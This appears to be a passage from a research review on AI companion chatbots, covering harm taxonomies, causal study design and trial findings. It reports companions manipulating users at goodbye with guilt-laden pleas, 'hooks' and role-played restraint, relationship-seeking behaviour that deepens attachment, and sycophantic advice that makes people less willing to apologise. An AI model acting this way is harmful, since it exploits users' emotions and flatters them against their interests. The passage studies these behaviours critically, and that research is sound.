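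Adults also disagree about what belongs on a list of harms to children. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents worried about companions that promote values at odds with the family's beliefs on subjects such as sexual identity and politics. Experts in child development worried more that a companion can't teach a child to read real facial expressions or tone of voice. If a classification counted conflict with family values as a harm, whether a conversation about sexual identity was harmful would depend on the family's beliefs.

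Culture matters for similar reasons. Chandra and colleagues surveyed only people living in the United States, and Nguyen and colleagues studied only English-speaking adults. Egal and Taskin note that Arabic safety benchmarks focus on the model's words, as English ones do. A test written in English might miss a disclosure of abuse from a child who mixes dialects or approaches sensitive subjects indirectly. A companion's plea to stay may also be hard to judge across cultures, because telling a departing friend that you'll be lonely could be pressure in one place and good manners in another.

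### Types of relationship, and their benefits

Alabed and colleagues (2024) classify relationships with conversational AI rather than harms. They sort users by how closely the AI's traits match their own and how far they have made the AI part of their identity. This gives four types of relationship: functional (for tasks), aspiring (for personal growth), committed (a deep emotional bond) and replacement (a substitute for human relationships).

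The relationship types could help predict who is at risk. If a companion says "I'll be lonely", someone in a committed relationship with it might cancel dinner plans, while someone in a functional one would probably ignore the message. The replacement type is less useful for prediction because its definition already includes the loss of human relationships, so researchers could not discover that it leads to that loss.

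People may not fall into such distinct types anyway. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used AI socially. Their method, latent profile analysis, looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. It used five measures:

- how much usefulness motivated the person
- how enriching the exchanges felt
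- how much the person felt in sync with the AI
- how far the person thought it could have feelings
- how much it felt like part of the person's self

Sahandi and Banks found five groups along a single scale, from treating the AI as a useful object to having an intimate bond with it. Practical motives and companionship tended to go together, so a relationship may be both functional and committed. The study used different measures from Alabed and colleagues, so it does not directly test the four types.

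The same survey shows why a list of harms needs a matching list of benefits. People in the closer groups were much more likely to say that the relationship gave them care, closeness and belonging, yet the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Measuring only one of these would give a misleading picture. The survey collected data only once, so it can't show whether the bond caused either result.

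Knox and colleagues discuss five benefits, each the opposite of a harm on their list: better emotional well-being, more autonomy, better human relationships, more social belonging, and more time, money or energy to spare. For belonging, they cite ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older people contact their relatives, and Pengu, an app in which two people raise a virtual pet together. Pairing benefits with harms is useful because they define harm in terms of being worse off overall. But six of the eleven harms have no matching benefit. One of the six is death, although Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit companions with easing suicidal thoughts.

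### Is attachment to a machine a harm in itself?

Some disagreements between the schemes are about values. Chandra and colleagues list emotional attachment as a negative impact, and their definition includes neglect of real-world connections. Nguyen and colleagues say attachment can be meaningful without reducing anyone's well-being or autonomy, and they count it as harm only when it comes with distress, trouble disengaging or some other bad consequence.

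The philosopher Robert Nozick provides the best argument that something can be wrong even when no one feels bad. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and argued that many would refuse to plug in because they want to have friends, not just to feel as if they do. By this reasoning, if a chatbot replaces Maya's friends, she loses something valuable even if she stays content for the rest of her life, and no loneliness questionnaire would detect the loss.

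Sahandi and Banks, by contrast, argue that bonds with AI are valid experiences rather than mistakes. A housebound man who has no visitors and loves his AI companion has given up no friendship for it, and it is hard to say what he has lost through the attachment. Nozick's argument against replacing people with machines is strong, but it is much weaker when applied to attachment that takes nothing from anyone.

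Keeping attachment and neglect separate also has a practical benefit, because researchers cannot test whether one leads to the other if a single label covers both.

### Is simulated feeling deception?

When a companion says it will be lonely, the company that sells it usually has no good reason to believe this. The line works because the user responds as if someone would be hurt. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not help much. Sahandi and Banks recount experiments since the 1990s showing that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers aren't human.

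But deception in Knox and colleagues' sense requires the user to end up with a false belief, and many users may not have one. Sahandi and Banks found that people could have deep companionship with an AI without thinking it had feelings. Like readers who cry over a novel, these users may respond emotionally without being deceived.

That finding weakens the charge of deception but doesn't rule it out. Someone who denies on a questionnaire that a chatbot has feelings may be less sure when it begs her to stay, and some Replika users in Laestadius and colleagues' study did worry about how their chatbot felt. The plea can also be morally wrong even if it deceives no one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that once a person sees a companion as a friend, its apparent concern can influence them. "Manipulation" is a safer label for Maya's exchange than "deception" because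 it doesn't depend on what she believes about the chatbot's mind.

### How far should an adult's own choice count?

Few people think a company should stop adults from spending their evenings on video games or living as hermits. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern "overreliance" can carry assumptions about how people ought to seek support and share intimacy. Those assumptions most affect people who have few other sources of support.

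But Maya's desire to comfort her companion tonight may conflict with what she wants for her life, which includes keeping her friends. If a product uses guilt to exploit the first desire, the company that makes it can hardly claim to respect her choice.

Removing the plea takes no option away from her, since she can still cancel dinner. The objection to paternalism is therefore weak against that change. It is much stronger against time limits for adults or a ban on romantic companions.

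The difficult case is an adult who deliberately picks a character like Character.AI's "possessive boyfriend". The jealousy is part of what she chose, so removing it overrides her decision. A company could keep the jealousy within the story but have the character drop it when she says she really has to go. She would keep most of what she asked for, but perhaps not all, because some users may also want the character to plead with them to stay.

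## What evidence would show that a design feature causes harm?

Whether a company should remove a companion's pleading depends partly on whether the pleading hurts anyone. The surveys people often cite, in which companion users are worse off than non-users, are weak evidence of harm because the same gap can appear even when companions have no effect.

### A gap with no effect behind it

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 400 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use an AI companion, and so do a tenth of the others. Low well-being affects 60% of the lonely people and 20% of the others. These rates are the same for people who use a companion and people who don't.

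| | Users | Users with low well-being | Non-users | Non-users with low well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 200 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| Not lonely | 60 | 12 | 540 | 108 |
| Total | 260 | 132 (51%) | 740 | 228 (31%) |

A survey would find low well-being in 51% of users and 31% of non-users, even though the companion had no effect on anyone. The gap arises because 77% of users are lonely, compared with 27% of non-users.

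The usual remedy is to compare lonely users with lonely non-users. Here, 60% of both groups have low well-being, so the comparison removes the false gap entirely, but only if the survey measures loneliness well. Suppose it asks one yes-or-no question and a fifth of people give the wrong answer. Among those who say they are lonely, 57% of users and 44% of non-users would then have low well-being, so most of the false gap would remain. Researchers would also have to think of every other confounder, such as illness or a recent divorce, and measure those well too.

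Confounding affects real surveys of AI use. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, the Stanford study of Character.AI users, people with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and had lower well-being. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports that daily AI users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. That survey had 20,847 respondents, but a larger sample reduces only the role of chance and does not remove confounding.

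*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, shows why a correlation between AI companionship and depression may not mean that one causes the other. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more depressive symptoms, but the link was a little stronger for those who used it for programming. A heavy workload seems a likelier explanation for the programming result than the AI itself, and some other factor could similarly explain the companionship result.

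### Having a companion, using it more, and one feature

"Companions harm people", "heavy use harms people" and "pleading harms people" are different claims. The same user could be better off with a companion than without one, but worse off for every hour of use beyond the first, and worse off because the companion pleads. A study that establishes one of these claims provides little evidence about the other two.

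| Design | Question it can answer | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of access | Does having a companion help or harm? | People stick to their assigned group | The group without a companion finds another chatbot |
| Paid abstention | What happens when existing users stop? | Stopping briefly reverses the effect of having it | Users miss it at first, or spend the payment on going out |
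| Random assignment of amount | Does using it more help or harm? | People keep to their ration | Rationed use feels different from free use |
| Random assignment of a feature | Does this feature help or harm? | The versions differ only in that feature | The feature changes other things too |
| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | What did a change in access or design do? | Both groups would otherwise have changed equally | Something else happens to one group |
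| Repeated surveys | Does earlier use predict later well-being? | Researchers have measured every important confounder | Lives change between surveys, and people drop out |

Random assignment works because chance decides which users get the feature. Lonely people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do people with any other trait, including traits nobody measured.

The result of an access trial depends on what the comparison group does instead. The trials that De Freitas reviews compared using a companion with using no app, journaling, watching YouTube or talking with another person. In one trial, the participants who texted a human had first met that person briefly, so any difference between the groups could partly reflect that meeting.

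Access trials also tend to recruit new users, whose first month of use may differ from Maya's second year. Studies that pay people to abstain start with existing users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 ChatGPT users, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Asking both groups to stop made their experiences more alike and was meant to keep dropout even, but 26% of the one-day group failed to finish, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the people who left were unusually lonely or busy, the remaining groups no longer match.

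Only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week could join, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. Of those who finished the two-week version, 19% had used AI when they were supposed to abstain. Researchers normally keep such people in their assigned group, because removing them would undo the random assignment, but keeping them tends to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually stopping.

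To test whether the amount of use causes harm, a trial would have to assign it, say ten minutes a day for some people and an hour for others. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, but because they chose how long to talk, this is a correlation, as open to confounding as any survey result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of using one.

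Researchers who can't control how much people use an AI companion could send a random half of users reminders to use it, then compare the two halves' well-being. This shows the effect of extra use only if the reminders don't affect well-being in any other way, and a daily message about loneliness might well affect it directly.

### When nobody can assign anything

Sometimes a company changes its product for some users and not others. Suppose it removes the pleading from its iPhone app in March but leaves the Android version alone until June. Average loneliness falls from 50 to 44 points among iPhone users and from 50 to 47 among Android users. The estimated effect of removing the plea is the difference between the two changes:

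(44 − 50) − (47 − 50) = −3 points

The subtraction removes any benefit both groups got from spring weather, but not the effect of something that influenced only one group. If iPhone users are younger and their exams ended in May, the three points could reflect relief that exams were over. Several earlier surveys in which the two groups changed by similar amounts would make the estimate more believable, though they couldn't rule out a coincidence in April.

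Repeated surveys follow the same people without any such change. Researchers can use them to account for earlier well-being and, with enough rounds, to compare each person with themselves, which removes confounders that stay fixed, such as upbringing. Confounders that change between surveys, such as a breakup, can still increase companion use and lower well-being.

The timing of each measurement also matters. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, but it measured later companion use, time with other people and later well-being all in the second survey. People who used companions more spent less time with others, but the data can't show which came first. About 63% of the original participants didn't take the second survey.

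### Why a feature rarely changes alone

The effect of voice is hard to test separately from other features. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the instructions that gave ChatGPT a neutral or an engaging voice also changed what it said. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day using the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 minutes using text. A companion report from OpenAI and MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that people in the voice groups could still type. A difference in loneliness between the trial's groups could come from the sound, the words or the extra time.

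Fang and colleagues adjusted for the extra time in their main analysis. That adjustment hides any harm an engaging voice does by keeping people talking, because it compares people who talked equally long. It also compares different sorts of people, since someone who spends ten minutes a day with a plain text chatbot may be lonelier, or keener to chat, than someone who spends ten minutes with an engaging voice.

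The effects of memory are similarly hard to isolate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 language models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. So a trial that gives half its users a companion with memory may also give them a more sycophantic one. This side effect depends on the model, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase from memory profiles in Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

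Users can also think a chatbot is more personalised because it is more eager for a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues made some chatbots more eager by altering the model's internal activity. Among people whose chatbot had no memory of past conversations, those with the more eager versions rated their chatbot 13 points higher for personalisation.

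Kirk and colleagues could see this because they used a factorial design, assigning memory and relationship-seeking separately. To separate the effects of memory and sycophancy, a company could build four versions of its companion, with and without memory, each with and without extra training to disagree when the user is wrong. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading could then check that memory hadn't changed how much the companion agreed with users in the versions meant to hold agreement steady.

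Even a carefully controlled feature can combine several behaviours. In that trial, relationship-seeking included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and the AI talking about itself. The researchers could adjust the overall strength of these behaviours very precisely, but could not tell which behaviour caused which effect.

Statistical adjustment offers only limited help. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains that a detailed enough description of a text also reveals whether the text contains the feature under study. Researchers who adjust for everything in a message that says "don't go yet" therefore also adjust for the plea, whose effect they want to measure, but if they adjust for too little, differences in length or warmth remain. The paper proposes removing information about the feature from the description before adjusting.

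A trial of a bundle of changes is still useful. A company deciding whether to launch memory needs to know how the launch would affect users, including through any increase in sycophancy. But if users become lonelier, the company shouldn't conclude from the trial alone that remembering personal details was the cause.

### Mediation and the missed evenings

A trial that randomly assigns some users to a companion that pleads with them to stay can show that pleading lowers well-being, but not that it does so by making users miss evenings with friends. Guilt or lost sleep might explain the result instead. Researchers use mediation analysis to try to measure how much of an effect passes through one such step.

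Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define that quantity with counterfactuals. Let t be 1 if Maya's companion pleads and 0 if it doesn't. M(t) is the number of evenings she would spend with friends in each case, and Y(t, m) is her well-being with version t and m evenings out. Then

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

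The last term describes a hypothetical case in which Maya's companion pleads but she goes out as often as she would if it didn't. Nobody can observe this case, so researchers need an extra assumption to estimate the indirect effect.

A common method estimates the harm a feature does through one of its effects by multiplying two numbers. Suppose a companion's pleading leads people to go out one evening less a week, and people who go out one evening more score half a point higher on a well-being scale. Multiplying the two gives a loss of half a point through missed evenings. Random assignment supports the first number, but the second is only a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how often to go out. People with good health and some spare money probably go out more and would feel better anyway. If that explains the whole half-point difference, the missed evenings did no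 harm, but the method would still give a loss of half a point.

The method is valid only if the number of evenings out is as good as random among people with the same version and the same measured background. Imai and colleagues show that without this kind of assumption, an ordinary trial can't even reveal whether the indirect effect is positive or negative when the step and the outcome are both yes-or-no measures. The standard method also fails if pleading ruins people's sleep and the lost sleep makes them both stay in and feel worse. Sleep is then a confounder that the feature itself causes, which the method can't handle even if researchers record everyone's sleep.

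A better experiment would also change the intermediate step, for example by randomly offering some participants in each group a paid dinner with friends. People can refuse, so the offer encourages evenings out without fixing their number, and the results apply mainly to people it persuades to go. The experiment also assumes that the dinner improves well-being only through the company, but a good meal could improve it too.

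Where that isn't possible, *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) recommends calculating how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Zhao and colleagues measured social contact one week into their trial and loneliness at the end, which puts the two in the right order. They still rightly call their mediation analysis exploratory.

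A designer deciding whether to remove the plea needs to know only its total effect. The intermediate step matters more to someone considering a different remedy, such as keeping the companion's personality but having it encourage users to go out.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If a feature raised loneliness by that much, the average person with the feature would be lonelier than about 54% of people without it, instead of 50%.

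To detect an effect of size d between two equal groups, a simple trial needs roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits false alarms when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570, because an effect a third as large needs nine times as many people.

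Many trials are too small to detect small effects. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial of memory and other personalisation, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) aimed for 380 people per group. This would give them at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3, even with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. Zhao and colleagues also planned for 0.3, but the effect on loneliness they found was 0.10. A simple comparison of 250 people per group, about the number who finished, would detect a true effect of that size only one time in five. Surveying people repeatedly improved their odds, but the result only narrowly passed the usual threshold. A trial of a few hundred people that finds no effect therefore hasn't shown that a feature is safe.

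Measuring people beforehand reduces the number of participants a study needs. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the requirement from 1,570 to about 565 people per group. Dropout increases the number researchers have to recruit. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 of 2,539 recruits finished. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 4,000 people per group to end with 1,570.

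Small average effects can matter. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* argues that small effects on individuals can add up across hundreds of millions of users. A small average may also hide severe harm to a few people. If a feature lowered the well-being of 5% of users by two standard deviations and didn't affect anyone else, the average drop would be 0.1 standard deviations.

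For rare events such as suicide attempts, the numbers become enormous. Suppose an event normally happens to 1 person in 10,000 during a trial and a feature doubles that risk. With p₁ and p₂ as the two risks, the formula becomes

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The trial would need about 235,000 people per group, or 470,000 in all. Researchers would expect about 24 events in one group and 47 in the other. No academic trial of companions comes close to that size, and only a large company could run one. Yet among 100 million users, the same doubling would mean 10,000 extra events.

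### Exposing people to a suspected harm

Testing whether a companion damages friendships by giving it to people who might be harmed needs a good justification. Removing an existing feature for half the users is easier to justify, because the other half keep what they would have had anyway. Once the company has strong evidence that the feature is harmful, the experiment is no longer acceptable, because the company should remove the feature for everyone.

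Consent is another difficulty. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a paper from OpenAI and MIT researchers, argues that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. But a participant who knows that her companion will plead with her not to leave may not take the plea seriously. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants beforehand that they will get one of several personalities, that some could be upsetting, and that they can leave the study at any time. The researchers would explain everything else afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues explained the experimental groups to participants after their study and let them have their data deleted.

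Protecting participants can also change what a trial tests. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed their chatbot making conversations more emotional, so they instructed it to stop in every group. That was the right decision, but it means their main trial can't show the effects of a chatbot that has memory and also makes conversations more emotional. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout and recruited from the general population, so their average results are weak evidence about people in crisis.

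No ethics board should let researchers assign suicidal people to a companion suspected of encouraging suicide. Researchers could still give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users while everyone else keeps the existing protections. Showing that the safeguard prevented deaths would again require hundreds of thousands of people, so most such trials would instead have to measure whether the companion gave fewer dangerous replies.

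## What have experiments on chatbot design and use found?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on several steps in Maya's graph. They have found clear effects on how long people talk and how they feel just afterwards, smaller effects on attachment and on what people expect from friends, and almost none on general well-being after three or four weeks.

### Attachment as an explanation

Attachment is the bond that makes a person seek someone out for safety and comfort. Psychologists first used the idea to explain how infants relate to their carers, then extended it to adults. De Freitas argues that AI companionship has all four of the usual signs of attachment: users keep the companion close (proximity maintenance), grieve when they lose it (separation distress), turn to it when they are upset (a safe haven), and draw confidence from it for the rest of their lives (a secure base).

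The evidence is uneven. In one survey De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. He concedes that the evidence is weakest for companions serving as a secure base. One of the better studies is a six-week trial in which students given a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students given nothing.

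He calls AI companions "hyper" attachment targets because they combine qualities that people rarely find together. A dog is always there and never judges, but it can't discuss a divorce. A friend can discuss it, but isn't always available and may take the other side.

The first two signs arguably also fit a mobile phone, which people carry everywhere and hate to lose. But De Freitas also makes a prediction that goes beyond habit: if an experiment made some users more attached to a companion, its displays of distress should become more effective at keeping them from leaving. Testing this would take two randomised steps, one to create the attachment and one to vary the companion's goodbye, and so far researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

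### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's behaviour can create attachment. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started the conversations reached the end.

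Each week, participants rated how sad they were that that week's conversations had ended. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher than people with the relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on how likely they were to want AI companionship in future. The largest of these differences was 14 points, on whether they saw the chatbot more as a friend than a tool.

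Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, 0.5 on a scale where ordinary Llama is 0 and the warmest version is 1. Among 100 other models scored on the same scale, the median for those released in 2025 was about 0.28, and newer models tended to score higher than older ones. So commercial assistants were moving towards the level that produced the most attachment in this trial.

The appeal of the warm versions faded. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because the cold versions had become more engaging to them. Over the same month, sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They found that pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that it appears in one extra person for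 every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations also cover emotional topics, they estimate one extra person for every 11.

The comparison with addiction is overstated. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to be a little sad when something ends. The 23% is not a rate of dependence either. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Such ratings vary from week to week, so even someone whose feelings never changed would be placed in one of the groups. The one in 23 is better evidence because this variation should affect the warm and cold versions alike, but the effect is modest.

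At the end of the trial, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. On average, people who used warm versions were no more likely to do so than people who used cold ones. The evidence that warmth creates attachment therefore comes mostly from what people reported about their feelings rather than how they behaved.

After four weeks, the warm and cold groups had the same average emotional health, a combined score for mood, anxiety and general well-being (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The narrow interval makes even a fairly small average effect unlikely. Social health, which covered loneliness and social ties, didn't differ significantly either. But everyone in the comparison had a chatbot, so the result can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

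The topic did make a slight difference. People who discussed their feelings had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. The people who discussed their feelings did no worse than a group in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy debaters did better than that group. A month of talking about feelings may therefore have done no damage, but also not brought the benefit that debating policy did. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

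The trial's warm versions probably also agreed with people more often, which complicates the result on attachment. In tests without participants, pushing the model from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 37% to 89%. The trial used a narrower range, but some of the feeling of being understood may still have come from agreement rather than warmth.

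### Seeing a mind in the chatbot

If a chatbot that acts like a friend makes people more attached, it may be because they start to see it as someone. The relationship-seeking versions raised people's sense that AI seems conscious by 11 points out of 100. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) examined what might follow from this perception in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

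The two groups did not differ in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with one's friendships, family and community) or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. But with about 78 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The trial makes a large effect of three weeks with Replika unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one.

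The groups did differ on one measure, a scale of wanting someone to talk to, support and company. After one and two weeks, the Replika group scored about 1.9 out of 5, compared with 1.5, but by day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The higher scores could mean that Replika made people keener to see their friends, or that it left them feeling short of company. Participants reported what they wanted "right now", but not from whom.

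Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. People who wanted more social contact on day 1 tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their relationships, usually a good one. In a mediation analysis, seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting contact and reporting an effect.

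That analysis is weak evidence about cause. Researchers randomly assigned who got Replika, but not who saw a mind in it. Participants also rated both the mind and the effect on their relationships in the same surveys, so someone who gives generous ratings would score high on both. In the word-game group, people who saw more of a mind in their games also reported that the games had affected their relationships more. Wordle has no mind, so at least part of that link probably comes from how people answer questionnaires. On the separate measure of social health, seeing Replika as humanlike made no detectable difference.

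The trial also gives a reason to doubt that companions are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. Among participants who answered a survey four weeks after it ended, 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting. But researchers had paid these users to try a companion, and someone who downloads one because they are lonely may find it much harder to stop using it.

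### Voice and topic

Fang and colleagues found that a warm, human-sounding voice created less dependence than text. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also randomised whether participants discussed a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal one, or anything they liked.

Researchers measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it. Compared with text, the neutral voice lowered the final score by an estimated 0.07 and the engaging voice by 0.11. Loneliness was also lower with voice, by 0.04 and 0.03 respectively on a four-point scale. These differences are tiny, and the estimates adjust for how long people talked, which could hide some harm from voice.

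The study could also have missed an effect because the researchers took their starting measure of dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week. If one version made people dependent in the first few days, the analysis would treat part of that dependence as if it existed before the study. Average dependence was only 1.45 at that point, close to the bottom of the scale, so no design could have reduced it much.

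The text chatbot probably differed from the voice versions in more than sound. The researchers classified 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The engaging voice ignored the user's boundaries in 14% of messages, compared with 3% for text. People also confided more when they typed, perhaps because nobody nearby could hear them. The result therefore applies to three particular products from early 2025 and doesn't prove that adding a voice is safe.

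In the trial by Fang and colleagues, personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than free conversation (0.03 points) but less dependence (0.06 points). In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional topics raised reliance by nearly 9 points out of 100. These results could both be right, because the trials measured different things and used different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. People who have spent a month discussing their careers and relationships will naturally say yes more often than people who have spent it debating UK policy. Fang and colleagues asked about distress and need, and compared personal topics with whatever participants chose to discuss.

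People in the trial chose how long to talk, so the link between longer use and loneliness is only a correlation. The same is true of the findings that heavier users ended up more dependent and less sociable, and that the benefits of voice disappeared with heavy use.

Another result is closer to a real experiment because participants in the voice groups got a male-sounding or female-sounding voice at random. Those given a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended up lonelier (by 0.17) and more dependent (by 0.16), and these differences are larger than those between voice and text. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and they tested many personal characteristics, so it could be a fluke, but testing it again would be inexpensive.

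### What a plea at goodbye does

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how often companions respond manipulatively when a user says goodbye, for example by begging the user to stay, and whether such replies keep people chatting. They had GPT-4o play a user in six companion apps, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the behaviour is avoidable.

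The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

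| Reply to the goodbye | What the companion says or does | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Says goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook | Has one more thing to say first | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand | Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Too soon | Is surprised that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
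| Neediness | Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, but this makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly wrote anything afterwards. The most effective tactic, the hook, added about 80 seconds. Neediness, the tactic Maya's companion uses, added 26 seconds.

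This is good evidence for one arrow in Maya's graph, the one from pleading to longer sessions. But participants stayed only half a minute, compared with Maya's hour, and the experiment didn't measure whether pleading leads people to see less of their friends. It may overstate the effect on real users, because participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions and few had anywhere else to be. It may also understate the effect, because they had known Jessie for only a quarter of an hour, while Maya has known her companion for months.

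Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect, and anger helped explain why people answered the other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, which counts against the idea that pleading works through guilt. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving. Among those who got the needy reply, about a fifth pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", and over half answered politely.

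De Freitas's later theory could still be right, since people may feel guilty only about a companion they have come to care for. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the researchers tested whether longer acquaintance matters and found that the hook worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. But fifteen minutes is too short to form a relationship, and the hook relies on curiosity rather than care. A more useful experiment would give the needy reply to people who had used a companion for months.

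The last column of the table suggests which tactics companies will keep. Users dislike neediness and restraint enough to think about leaving, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to drop those two tactics. It has less reason to drop the hook, which kept people chatting longest and put them off no more than a plain goodbye did. A regulator who relied on complaints would probably hear least about the hook, even though it is the most effective tactic.

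### Agreeable advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) studied what happens when a chatbot takes a user's side in a personal conflict. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

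They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, the agreeable chatbot made people surer that they were in the right, by 2.0 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 in the real ones. It made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. People also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in *Science*, covering three experiments and 2,405 people.

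These effects are large for a single conversation, but they are based on what people said straight afterwards that they would do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. In the second experiment, the researchers also didn't know who had been at fault. If some participants had been in the right, the agreeable chatbot gave them accurate advice, and their lower willingness to apologise was reasonable. This is less likely because the researchers chose conflicts that resembled cases where the forum had blamed the poster, but it is still possible.

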